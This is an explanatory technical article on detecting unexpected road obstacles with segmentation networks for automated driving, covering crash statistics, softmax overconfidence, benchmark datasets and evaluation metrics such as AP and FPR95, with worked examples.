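# Anomaly segmentation of unexpected road obstacles for automated driving

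## What unexpected road objects are and why segmentation networks miss them

Anomaly segmentation is the computer-vision task of marking the pixels in a street image that belong to objects a program was not trained to label. Its main use is automated driving. A car's camera network typically assigns every pixel to one of a few classes, such as road, car or person, which engineers choose before the car is driven. Roads can also contain objects outside these classes, such as a shredded tyre, a deer or a mattress that fell off a trailer. The network has no label for these objects, so it gives their pixels the wrong one, and the software that steers and brakes may then treat a solid object as free road.

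A car may hit an unexpected object if its detector misses it, or brake hard unnecessarily with traffic behind it if the detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. *Lost and Found* (2016), a paper about small hazards such as lost cargo, introduced one of the first test sets for the problem. Research has since expanded from cameras to include LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

### What lies on the road and whom it hurts

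Crash records are the best available measure of the harm such objects do when people drive. The newest US estimate comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025). National crash databases record only that a vehicle hit or avoided a "non-fixed object", which may or may not be debris. The foundation's researchers therefore read 901 police reports from Michigan, the only state they knew of that publishes full reports with the officer's narrative, and calculated how often debris had played a part in each type and severity of crash. They applied those shares to the national totals and estimated that debris played a part in an average of 53,287 police-reported crashes a year from 2018 to 2023, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year (95% confidence interval for deaths 55 to 89).

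Technical papers still cite an older, higher estimate. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), a paper on LiDAR data, gives more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year for 2011 to 2014. These figures come from the same foundation's *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011–2014* (Tefft, 2016), which estimated 50,658 crashes, 125 deaths and a slightly lower 9,805 injuries. The fall from 125 deaths to 72 does not show that roads became safer, and the foundation warns against comparing the two estimates. Tefft had only 132 crash reports to check, too few to treat severe crashes separately. The larger Michigan sample showed that severity makes a difference. Among crashes whose codes pointed to possible debris, the narratives confirmed it in 74% of those without injury but in only 28% of those that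 killed or seriously injured someone.

In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's data, nearly 90% of debris crashes involved a vehicle striking an object or an object striking a vehicle, yet 49% of the deaths came after a driver had avoided the object and then crashed. Dividing deaths by crashes gives about 6 deaths per 1,000 crashes in which the driver avoided the object, against 0.8 per 1,000 in which a vehicle hit something already lying in the road. Part of that gap exists because a swerve that ends safely leaves no police report. Even so, an automated vehicle that reacts violently to a cardboard box can cause more harm than hitting the box would.

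These counts treat a dead animal in the lane as debris but leave out live animals, which account for far more crashes. The foundation's project page *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) reports 350,000 police-reported crashes, 42,000 injuries and 300 deaths involving deer and other large animals in 2017, and an update is under way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counts only fatal crashes that began with a collision with an animal. Its *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) lists 210 such deaths in 2024 and 234 in 2023, the most in any year since the series began in 1975.

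Police figures also substantially under-represent large-animal crashes, according to VTRC, Virginia's transportation research council. Insurers' figures are consistent with this. Michigan Public (2025) reports State Farm's figure of 1.7 million animal-related collision claims between summer 2024 and summer 2025, and *Wildunfälle* (Fiedler, 2025) reports that German insurers paid more than €1.1 billion in 2024 for over 750 collisions with wild animals a day. Most of these collisions damage the car but leave its occupants unharmed. The Wisconsin DOT counted 17,717 deer crashes involving passenger vehicles in 2025, which killed two people, and 223 involving motorcycles, which killed four.

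NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the US road-safety agency's yearly compilation, lists 6.1 million police-reported crashes and 40,901 deaths for 2023, so debris is involved in a little under 1% of crashes and about 0.2% of deaths. These shares do not carry over to automated cars, which have a much shorter record of collisions and recalls. A human driver who hits a sofa usually noticed it too late or was going too fast to stop. A car whose network labels the sofa as road could drive into it in daylight with plenty of time to brake, and human crash statistics include almost no failures of that kind.

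### How a network gives every pixel a label

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label. The classical design labels pixels one by one.

1. The image enters as a grid of numbers, three colour values per pixel.
2. Many layers of computation turn the grid into a feature vector for each pixel or small block of pixels. The vector is a list of numbers that summarises the spot and a wide area around it.
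3. A last layer computes one raw score per class from each feature vector. These raw scores are the logits.
4. A function called softmax turns the logits of a pixel into positive numbers that add up to 1.
5. The class with the highest number becomes the label.

For a logit $z_k$ of class $k$, the softmax value is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes on the list.

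For a pixel in the middle of a lost tyre, a simplified network with three classes might output logits of 7 for road, 3 for car and 2 for pole. Softmax exponentiates these to $e^7 \approx 1096.6$, $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which add up to 1124.1. Dividing by this sum gives road a probability of $1096.6 / 1124.1 = 0.976$, car 0.018 and pole 0.007. The network therefore labels the pixel as road with an apparent certainty of 98%.

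No set of logits could have prevented the tyre from getting one of the three labels. The denominator contains only the classes on the list, so the whole of the probability has to go to them. Two further sets of logits for the same pixel show what this does to the meaning of the number:

| Logits for road, car, pole | Softmax values | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 3, 2 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | road |
| −3, −7, −8 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | road |
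| 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | road |

Every logit in the second row is ten points lower than in the first, which could indicate weak support for all three classes, the desired response to a tyre. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives both rows the same output and discards the information about their overall level. In the third row, the softmax value is low enough to serve as a warning, but the label is still road, so software that reads only the labels gets no warning.

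### Why the score is often high on objects never seen

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the field's best-known benchmark, reports that networks are often overconfident on objects absent from their training data. This makes uncertainty unreliable as an alarm. If networks reliably produced outputs like the third row on unfamiliar objects, flagging every pixel with a low top score would nearly solve the problem.

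Training is part of the reason. For each labelled pixel, training computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the softmax value of the correct class, and adjusts the network to reduce it. On a true road pixel with logits 7, 3 and 2, the loss is 0.025. Doubling the logits to 14, 6 and 4 raises the softmax value for road to 0.9996 and lowers the loss to 0.0004. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps between logits, even on pixels the network already classifies correctly. No training pixel trains the network to give every class a low score, because every pixel that counts toward the loss has one correct class.

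Because of the geometry of the last layer, these wide gaps also occur for new objects. Each logit is a weighted sum of the feature values, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space and each class's region extends without limit. The feature vector of an unfamiliar object therefore always falls in the region of some known class. If it falls far from the boundary, the gap between the logits is large and softmax returns a value close to 1, however far the vector is from those of any road or car in the training images. The softmax value measures how far one known class scores above the others, but the network was never trained to measure whether the object resembles any of them.

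An object's surroundings probably add to the effect. A feature vector describes the area around a point as well as the point itself, and in the training images nearly every small dark patch surrounded by asphalt was road, such as a shadow, a repair or an oil stain. A tyre lying flat on the road closely matches this pattern.

Segmentation networks tend to be overconfident on unknown objects, but they give many of them lower scores or a patchwork of conflicting labels. Many of the detection methods developed since rely on these signs. Overconfidence also occurs with LiDAR. When Nekrasov and colleagues adapted image-based detectors to LiDAR point clouds, their models segmented the known classes well but still tended to assign anomalous objects to known classes with high confidence.

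How much a wrong label matters depends on the label. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) distinguishes between networks misclassifying an unknown object and overlooking it entirely. A car that brakes for people will also brake for a deer labelled "person". If a tyre is labelled "road", however, the systems that use the camera network's output have no obstacle to brake for.

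### The nineteen classes, the void label and why a longer list does not help

Most camera networks in this field learn from Cityscapes, a collection of street images from German and nearby cities with a label for each pixel. It has 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, each 2048 by 1024 pixels. The standard list has 19 known classes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. A network with this list computes about 40 million softmax values for a full-size image, none of which represents an animal, a tyre or a piece of furniture.

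Some pixels in Cityscapes belong to none of the nineteen classes. Labellers marked them as void, and the usual training procedure skips them, so void is not a class the network can choose and its output on those pixels is accidental. Objects in void regions still differ from objects that were absent from training, because the network processed their pixels without labels. Nekrasov and colleagues found that LiDAR detectors reacted strongly to objects such as parking meters and utility boxes that had been present but unlabelled in training. They excluded these objects from scoring because they would have distorted the results.

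Adding classes would probably solve only part of the problem. Tyres are common enough that a tyre class might well help. In the 426 Michigan crash reports that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety sorted by type of debris, vehicle parts, overwhelmingly tyres, accounted for about 29% of crashes after weighting. The rest included sofas, kayaks, paddleboards, barbecue grills, ladders, pallets, wheelbarrows, branches, heaps of dirt, concrete and roadkill. In another 29% of crashes, police described the object only as unknown or with a phrase like "large piece of metal". It is hard to see which class a labeller would have prepared for an object that a police officer, with time to look around and ask questions, could not name.

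Each new class also needs examples, which take a long time to collect. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded several hours of ordinary driving to find objects on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway, but only two of their 70 labelled sequences with anomalies came from these recordings, and they staged the other 68. They regard a separate label for every possible object as impractical and note that existing datasets tend to group the remaining objects as "other object", a class that benchmarks then ignore.

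Training a network on the objects in the void regions of its training data as a catch-all "other" class gives it examples of only those objects. A network that has learned to label parking meters and utility boxes as "other" will not necessarily put a mattress in the same class. Nekrasov and colleagues point to evaluations in which methods that rely on unknown objects in the void regions did poorly on real anomalies.

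### Anomaly, obstacle, odd-looking car and bad weather

Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car in a colour absent from that data is not an anomaly, because it still belongs to the car class. Whether an object is an anomaly also depends on which classes the training data includes. A traffic cone is an anomaly for a network trained on the nineteen Cityscapes classes, but not for one trained with a cone class.

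A road obstacle, by contrast, is any object standing or lying on the drivable road, whatever its kind. A stationary car in the lane is an obstacle even though cars are a familiar class, while a cow in a field is an anomaly but not an obstacle, because it is off the road. Domain shift is a change of place, weather, light or camera between training and use, with no new kind of object in view. For example, snow on a familiar street changes nearly every pixel in the image but adds no object that the vehicle must avoid.

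| Scene | Anomaly (Cityscapes list) | Road obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Mattress in the lane | yes | yes |
| Cow in a field beside the road | yes | no |
| Known car model stopped in the lane | no | yes |
| Car in a never-seen colour, parked off the road | no | no |
| Fresh asphalt patch of a different shade | no | no |
| Familiar empty street under snow | no | no |

The cases in the last three rows cause false alarms. A detector that reacts to anything unlike its training images will flag snow and new asphalt, and a car relying on it would brake unnecessarily. Even people who build the tests find it hard to separate these cases from real anomalies. Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their numerical comparisons because the domain shift was so large. Where a strong shift made it unclear whether a region was anomalous,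 they labelled it void.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an anomaly is only as precise as the classes it refers to. Cityscapes has a class for cars. Most people would include a van in it, but a rickshaw has wheels, a driver and passengers and yet looks little like anything on a German street. Nobody can say exactly where between the two "car" stops applying, so whether a benchmark rewards or penalises a detector for flagging the rickshaw depends on a labeller's decision. Older data has the same problem. In Lost and Found, Chan and colleagues observe, children count as anomalies and other people do not.

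The rickshaw's class hardly matters when a car is about to hit it. Chan and colleagues therefore set up a second task alongside anomaly segmentation, in which a detector has to find every region of the road that is not drivable, whether or not the object there belongs to a known class. The labeller only has to decide whether an object is on the road, not what it is, and a patch of asphalt that merely looks different counts as drivable. The LiDAR definition from Nekrasov and colleagues also focuses on objects that may endanger the vehicle, above all on the driving surface, but requires that they be absent from the training data.

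The obstacle definition settles the dispute over terminology, but not how a car should respond to an obstacle. It covers every object that the drivable area visually encloses, regardless of weight or hardness, so a stuffed toy (one of the objects in the benchmark's images) counts the same as a tree stump. A car has good reason to stop for the stump, but whether it should brake sharply for the toy with a lorry close behind depends on information that pixel labels don't contain.

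## The datasets built to test detection of unexpected objects

Testing a detector requires images of objects absent from its training data, with every pixel of those objects labeled. Ordinary driving produces very few such images, so researchers have made or collected their own. Some teams placed objects on real roads. Others searched the web for photographs of unusual street scenes, pasted cut-out objects into existing images, or added 3D models to a driving simulator. A few removed an ordinary class, such as bicycles, from the training data and treated it as unknown.

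Each of these methods leaves something out, and a detector can score well because the test set lacks cases it would get wrong. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 16 such datasets in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* and found that those with real, rare objects are usually very small.

### Lost and Found: objects laid on streets near Stuttgart

Researchers from the carmaker Daimler and two German universities built Lost and Found by laying objects on streets and parking lots around Stuttgart and driving towards them. Two cameras mounted 21 cm apart filmed each approach, so software could estimate distance from the difference between the two views. The paper, *Lost and Found*, lists 112 stereo sequences from 13 street scenarios, with 37 types of obstacle. Labellers outlined the obstacles in every tenth frame, 2,104 frames in total.

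The obstacles include a pallet, a football and traffic cones. The team chose them to represent what may turn up on a road, and it picked difficult places with uneven road profiles, long viewing distances and strong changes of light. It treated some objects lower than 5 cm as harmless and left them out of its results, which therefore do not cover the flattest debris.

The Lost and Found dataset has 1,036 training frames from eight places and 1,068 test frames from five other places. The test frames show 35 objects, 26 of which also appear in the training frames. This overlap affects how to interpret a score, because a detector trained on Lost and Found has had those 26 objects in its training data, while a network trained only on Cityscapes has had almost none of the 35.

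The labels cover only the obstacles and the free road surface. About 15% of the pixels in the test images are labelled as normal road and 0.12% as obstacle, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a detector raises false alarms on house fronts or trees. All recordings come from one region in clear weather, with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. Many frames are nearly identical, so the two thousand labelled frames show far fewer different situations. Chan and colleagues show one test sequence that contributes 18 images of the same obstacle in the same place.

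Chan and colleagues also criticise the labels, which count children and bicycles as anomalies. A detector that correctly recognises a child as a person therefore loses points for missing an anomaly. They removed the images with children, bicycles or invalid labels, which reduced the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043 and the number of labelled obstacle regions from 1,864 to 1,709.

The original paper reports 1,068 test frames, not 1,203. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to extra test frames in the online package. Two studies reporting results on the Lost and Found test set may therefore have used different images. Huang and colleagues also found faults in the road labels. The labelled free space is a four-sided shape whose lower edge starts at the tip of the badge on the car's bonnet, and does not follow the real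 edge of the drivable surface. A network trained on these labels may learn the four-sided shape.

### Fishyscapes: pasted objects and hidden labels

Hermann Blum and colleagues corrected some of these faults when they built the Fishyscapes benchmark in 2019. Bogdoll and colleagues report that Blum's team dropped the Lost and Found sequences in which the obstacles are bicycles or children and drew finer masks for the rest, including the background. This part of the benchmark, FS Lost and Found, has 100 validation images with public labels and 275 test images. About 81% of the pixels in the validation images now count as normal, so false alarms on buildings lower the score.

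Two other parts use pasted objects. For FS Static, the team blended objects cut from Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs, into validation images from Cityscapes. The objects include cows, cats, sofas, aeroplanes and television sets. The program that inserts an object can also record which pixels it covers, so labelling takes almost no work, which let the team produce 1,000 test images. For FS Web, the team used objects from the internet and published neither the images nor the labels.

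An object pasted into a street image, such as a cow, may have edges that are too sharp or lighting that does not match the scene, and a detector could learn to find these traces instead of unfamiliar objects. To guard against this, Blum and colleagues also altered the Cityscapes images themselves, so that an edited pixel does not by itself indicate an anomaly. They also pasted in objects of known classes to identify detectors that merely react to pasting. Bogdoll and colleagues still consider images mixed in this way unrealistic.

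Blum and colleagues keep the test labels private and compute the test scores themselves. This protects FS Lost and Found less well, because the original images and their coarser labels were already public.

Every Fishyscapes image shows a daytime scene in clear weather, on streets much like those in the training data. For *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) collected 160 labelled images with more varied road surfaces, called Road Obstacles. They compared detectors on both datasets, scoring only the road area. One detector, which learns what the feature vectors of normal Cityscapes pixels look like and flags whatever differs, reached an average precision (AP, from 0 to 100, higher is better) of 61.1 on the FS Lost and Found validation images but 2.3 on the daylight images in Road Obstacles. Lis and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar road texture,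 which detectors of this kind treat as an anomaly.

### CAOS: simulated streets and held-out classes

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also published the CAOS benchmark in 2019. One of its two datasets, StreetHazards, consists of images from the driving simulator CARLA. The training images come from three simulated towns, the validation images from a fourth, and the 1,500 test images from two more. The team inserted 250 different 3D objects into the test images. Because the scenes are simulated, researchers can be certain that the training data contain no anomalies. However, Bogdoll and colleagues note that the objects often stand in implausible places or have the wrong size, and that most lie outside the area that matters for driving.

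CAOS also includes BDD-Anomaly, which treats existing object classes as anomalies instead of adding new objects. It draws on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues moved every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train into a test set of 810 images and kept the rest for training, so the training images contain none of these three classes. All the scenes are real, and they include night, rain and snow.

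Chan and colleagues ran no experiments on BDD-Anomaly because its three anomaly classes all appear in Cityscapes. They also found ordinary objects mislabelled as trains or bicycles.

Held-out classes can also resemble the classes a network was trained on. A network trained on buses, for example, may reasonably label a train as a bus. Vistas-NP (2020), the largest dataset in the survey with 11,167 labelled test images, avoids such look-alikes by holding out every class related to humans. The test is large and has few ambiguous cases, but detectors score better by flagging pedestrians as unknown, which no car would need to do.

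### RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21

Chan and colleagues built the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark because the existing datasets had few kinds of real objects, relied on artificial images or had public labels that developers could tune their methods to. It has two test sets, RoadAnomaly21 for detecting anomalies anywhere in the image and RoadObstacle21 for detecting objects on the road.

RoadAnomaly21 is based on RoadAnomaly, a smaller set of web images from 2019. Chan and colleagues removed low-quality images and those without a clear road scene, corrected labelling mistakes and added 68 new images, for a total of 100. The images are openly licensed and come from around the world, and each shows a different scene. They contain 26 types of anomalous object, including elephants, horses, tractors, boat trailers and a piano. The only anomalies are animals in 59 images and unusual vehicles in another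 23.

These anomalies tend to be large. They cover 13.8% of all pixels in the dataset, and the average component, a connected patch of anomalous pixels, takes up 4.1% of its image. In an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, that equals a square about 290 pixels wide. This is probably partly because of how the images were selected. People photograph an elephant on a road when it is close enough to fill a good part of the frame, but few would upload a picture of a pallet 80 metres away, which a car travelling at speed has to detect.

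RoadObstacle21 is closer to that situation. Its 327 images include 105 daylight images from Lis and colleagues' Road Obstacles set, and the benchmark team took the other 222. They placed 31 types of object on roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed them at different distances, on gravel, brick, cracked asphalt, wet asphalt with leaves and a road that reflected the sun. The 388 obstacle components cover 0.12% of the pixels. The average component covers about 0.1% of its image, the area of a square about 45 pixels wide, and the smallest has 18 pixels.

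The counts that Chan and colleagues give for these and older test sets show how differently the datasets sample the problem:

| Test set | Images | Scenes | Object types | Components | Anomalous pixels | Normal pixels that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS Lost and Found (validation) | 100 | 12 | 7 | 165 | 0.23% | 81.1% |
| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | 810 | 3 | 1,231 | 0.83% | 81.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 262 | 13.83% | 82.2% |
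| Lost and Found (test) | 1,203 | 13 | 9 | 1,864 | 0.12% | 15.3% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 31 | 388 | 0.12% | 39.1% |

The table gives nine object types for Lost and Found, far fewer than the 35 test objects in the original paper. Nine is also the number of test objects missing from the training frames, so the table may count only those. RoadObstacle21 has the most object types in the table but the fewest scenes, so its strength is the variety of its objects rather than its places.

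### Which pixels count and who holds the labels

Each pixel in SegmentMeIfYouCan has one of three labels: anomaly (or obstacle), normal, or void. Void pixels do not affect the score. At least three people reviewed each labelled image.

RoadAnomaly21 defines an anomaly as anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. The labellers made an exception for things that nobody would regard as the unexpected object in the scene, such as mountains, water in the background and street lights. They marked these as void, so a detector is not penalised for failing to flag them.

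In RoadObstacle21, everything outside the road, about 61% of all pixels, is labelled void and excluded from scoring. A detector can therefore mark every tree and parked car beside the road as an obstacle without lowering its score. This matches the purpose of the task, but it effectively gives the detector a perfect outline of the road, which a car has to determine itself.

An experiment by Lis and colleagues shows how much depends on this outline. They set their detector to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in the FS Lost and Found test images. With the true outline of the road, it wrongly flagged 1.0% of the normal road pixels. When another network estimated the outline, it wrongly flagged 99.1%, because that network had left out parts of the road with obstacles on them. The detector never examined those obstacles, so it could not reach 95% without flagging nearly everything. Lis and colleagues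 argue that this failure is safe, because a car will not drive into an area that its software does not classify as road. That seems right for a single image, but as the car approaches an object, safety depends on the network leaving that object out of the road in frame after frame.

RoadObstacle21 contains no stationary cars because it includes only objects that also count as anomalies. This lets developers enter the same anomaly detector in both the anomaly and obstacle tasks, but it also makes a high score on RoadObstacle21 weak evidence that a detector would find a broken-down car.

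Chan and colleagues publish all the images but keep the test labels private. Developers send their predictions to the benchmark's server, which computes the scores for a public leaderboard. Chan and colleagues also provide 10 labelled images for RoadAnomaly21 and 30 for RoadObstacle21, so that developers can check that a method runs correctly. They advise against tuning on these images, because the images show too few road surfaces and types of obstacle to represent the test set.

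Private labels make it harder to fit a detector to the test set, but they do not prevent it entirely. Participants may train on any data, and most of the public images contain animals, so a developer who looks through them could train with more animals as stand-in anomalies.

### Video sequences and objects found in recorded driving

A car sees an obstacle in many successive images as it approaches, so video can show whether a detector keeps detecting an object from frame to frame and whether a false alarm soon disappears. RoadObstacle21 contains several images of some scenes but is poorly suited to this. Huang and colleagues found that its file numbers sometimes put the images in the wrong order or in reverse.

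In 2022, Kira Maag and colleagues published two datasets for tracking unknown objects. Street Obstacle Sequences contains 20 real video sequences with 13 types of object, such as bags, umbrellas and toys. The team labelled 1,129 of the 8,994 frames, with a separate mask for each object and an estimate of depth. CARLA-WildLife contains 1,210 simulated frames with 18 types of object, including dogs and traffic cones. All its objects stand on the road ahead, unlike most in StreetHazards. Both datasets show only daytime scenes in clear weather, without other vehicles or people, so they can't test how well a detector detects an obstacle that suddenly appears from behind the car in front.

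CODA (2022) uses objects from existing driving data rather than staged scenes. For the largest part of its first version, a program grouped LiDAR points into clusters, located the clusters in the camera image and kept those that an object detector could not classify. People then corrected these proposals, deleted false ones and added objects that the program had missed. The first version has 1,500 images and a later extension has nearly 4,900. CODA marks objects with rectangular boxes instead of pixel masks, so it is not suited to evaluating pixel-level segmentation. It also has no labels for LiDAR points, which the STU dataset later supplied for its own recordings. Most of the objects in the first version are at the side of the road. Searching by LiDAR cluster may also favour upright objects, since something lying flat on the asphalt returns few points that stand out from the road.

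### How the ways of obtaining anomalies compare

| Source of anomalies | Examples | Realism | Variety | Danger to the people collecting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects staged on real roads | Lost and Found, RoadObstacle21, Street Obstacle Sequences | High, but often without traffic | Up to a few dozen types, few places | Some, which limits where teams can work |
| Photographs from the web | RoadAnomaly21 | High, but biased towards large, striking objects | High, worldwide | None |
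| Objects pasted into photographs | FS Static, FS Web | Real parts, unnatural combination | Many objects, similar streets | None |
| Simulation | StreetHazards, CARLA-WildLife | Low to moderate | Many objects, few towns | None |
| Held-out classes | BDD-Anomaly, Vistas-NP | High, but the objects are common | Many scenes, few classes | None |
| Search through recorded driving | CODA | High | Up to a few dozen classes | No more than ordinary driving |

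Safety limits staged datasets because, as Bogdoll and colleagues point out, researchers cannot record anomalies that would create a dangerous driving situation. For example, nobody can responsibly film a ladder being dropped from a lorry in dense traffic, although detection systems need to handle such events. Pasted and simulated images avoid the danger, but a method that works on them may still fail on real roads.

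Staged images are probably the best evidence of whether a detector would find debris, because the objects, shadows and camera are real and the objects are small. Web images add places and animals that no team could arrange. Held-out classes provide the weakest evidence about rare objects, however large the dataset, because they include common objects such as bicycles. Combining datasets works only when their labelling rules agree. Bogdoll and colleagues consider FS Lost and Found, RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Street Obstacle Sequences similar enough to combine.

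All of these datasets test for missed objects more thoroughly than for false alarms. Every image in RoadAnomaly21 contains at least one anomaly, and the staged sets consist of drives toward an object. Most images from a car's camera show road with nothing unusual on it, so a detector that reacts wrongly to one in every thousand empty images would make the car brake far too often. None of these test sets has enough images of empty road to measure such a rate.

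### Why a good score does not certify a system

Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify that a system is fit for the road. Its datasets are "still not even close to sufficient" to represent every possible type of anomaly, and certification would require at least a larger dataset. They also warn that, as with any benchmark, researchers may design methods that fit the test too closely.

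The small size of the test sets supports the warning. Suppose a detector found all 388 components in RoadObstacle21, and these were a random sample of the obstacles cars meet. A standard rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trials, which would put the true miss rate below 3/388, or about 1 in 130, with 95% confidence. This bound is too optimistic because researchers picked the objects and photographed them in only eight kinds of scene. The sample is even smaller for false alarms. At ten images per second, 327 images amount to 33 seconds of driving, and a detector that raised one false alarm an hour would most likely raise none in that time.

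## How detection is measured, with a worked example

Most detectors give every pixel an anomaly score, which should be high on a lost tyre and low on the asphalt around it. To act on these scores, software needs a threshold above which it flags a pixel as anomalous. Lowering the threshold flags more of the tyre and misses fewer objects, but it also causes more false alarms, such as shadows.

The field's measures handle this trade-off differently. Average precision (AP) summarises performance across all thresholds. FPR95 uses only the threshold at which the detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels. Component F1 applies a threshold to turn the scores into a mask, then counts objects.

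### Precision, recall, AP and FPR95

Three ratios describe the result at any one threshold:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{flagged anomalous pixels}}{\text{all anomalous pixels}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged anomalous pixels}}{\text{all flagged pixels}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{flagged normal pixels}}{\text{all normal pixels}}$$

Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under that curve:

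$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are the precision and recall at the $n$-th threshold. Papers usually multiply AP by 100. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

As an example, an image has ten pixels, three belonging to an obstacle and seven to the road. Sorted from the highest score to the lowest, they are obstacle, road, obstacle, road, road, road, road, obstacle, road, road. Recall rises by a third at ranks 1, 3 and 8, where precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8, so AP is (1 + 0.667 + 0.375) / 3 = 0.68. Reaching 95% recall requires detecting all three obstacle pixels, so the threshold has to drop to the score at rank 8. This also flags five of the seven road pixels, so FPR95 is 71%.

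If the last obstacle pixel had ranked fourth instead of eighth, AP would have been 0.81 and FPR95 would have been 14%. A single low-scoring obstacle pixel therefore changes FPR95 far more than it changes AP.

### What a false positive rate means on RoadObstacle21

Chan and colleagues use AP as their main pixel measure because it emphasises the rare class, which here is obstacles. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels and evaluated normal road makes up 39.08%, so there are about 326 normal pixels for every obstacle pixel.

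In an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, these shares amount to about 810,000 normal pixels and 2,490 obstacle pixels. At 95% recall, a detector catches about 2,360 of the obstacle pixels. The simplest detector in the benchmark paper, which flags pixels whose highest softmax value is low, has an FPR95 of 16.6%. It wrongly flags about 134,500 normal pixels, so its precision is 2,360 / (2,360 + 134,500), a little under 2%. A detector with an FPR95 of 0.2% would wrongly flag about 1,600 pixels and have a precision of about 59%.

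The same calculation for RoadAnomaly21, where anomalies cover 13.83% of the pixels and normal areas 82.17%, gives very different results:

| FPR95 | False pixels per RoadObstacle21 image | Precision on RoadObstacle21 | Precision on RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 134,500 | 1.7% | 49% |
| 1% | 8,100 | 23% | 94% |
| 0.2% | 1,600 | 59% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 810 | 74% | 99% |

These figures are averages derived from the published pixel shares, not measurements on individual images. The assumed image size affects only the pixel counts, because precision depends on the ratio of normal to obstacle pixels. Single images can differ widely from the average. If an image contained only the smallest obstacle, which covers 18 pixels, 1,600 false pixels would mean a precision of about 1%.

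Even with a false positive rate of only 1%, more than three in four flagged pixels on RoadObstacle21 would be road. Another common measure, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, can also be misleadingly high, since a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate lies almost in the ideal corner of that curve. AP takes precision into account, so it drops when wrongly flagged pixels outnumber correctly flagged ones.

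Because AP depends on how common anomalies are, its values are not comparable across datasets. A detector that assigned scores at random would reach an AP of about 14 on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3 on RoadObstacle21, roughly the percentage of evaluated pixels that are anomalous in each. An AP of 20 is barely better than chance on the first dataset but far above chance on the second.

### When AP and FPR95 disagree

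Chan and colleagues include FPR95 for safety reasons, because it shows what share of normal pixels a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. The measure depends heavily on the anomalous pixels that are hardest to find. On the 30 validation images of RoadObstacle21, one detector had an AP of 90.4 and an FPR95 of 98.9%, while the softmax detector had an AP of only 43.4 but an FPR95 of 3.8%. The first detector probably ranked most obstacle pixels near the top but gave more than 5% of them scores as low as those of ordinary road, so catching 95% of them required a threshold so low that almost everything was flagged.

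*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025), which tests detectors on Indian road scenes, traces such values to particular objects. Two detectors trained on Cityscapes reached 80% recall at a false positive rate of 15% or less, but recall then stopped rising until the threshold was low enough to flag a large part of the normal pixels. At the threshold for 95% recall, Laskar and colleagues found anomalies that a detector still missed partly or completely, while it flagged most of the surrounding image as anomalous.

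An FPR95 near 100% is thus a poor measure of how often a car would brake unnecessarily, since no engineer would run a detector at that threshold. It does indicate that the detector scores some anomalies so low that a car using a sensible threshold would miss them.

FPR95 can also change a lot when AP hardly does. In *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues compared two ways of computing the anomaly score from the same network's output. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, applying an extra softmax to the scores raised AP from 69.4 to 70.8 but also raised FPR95 from 9.5% to 32.7%. A comparison based on AP alone would therefore favour the softmax version, despite its much higher false positive rate.

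### How a large object hides small ones

*Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (2022) points out that pixel measures give more weight to near and large obstacles because they fill more of the image. In RoadObstacle21, the largest obstacle has 77,435 pixels and the smallest 18, so finding the largest counts as much as finding about 4,300 of the smallest.

Suppose a test image shows a pallet covering 9,500 pixels close to the car and ten pieces of debris covering 50 pixels each further away. A detector that gives the pallet the highest scores and misses all the debris finds 9,500 of the 10,000 obstacle pixels, a recall of 95%. Its FPR95 is zero and its AP is at least 95%, even though it misses ten of the eleven objects.

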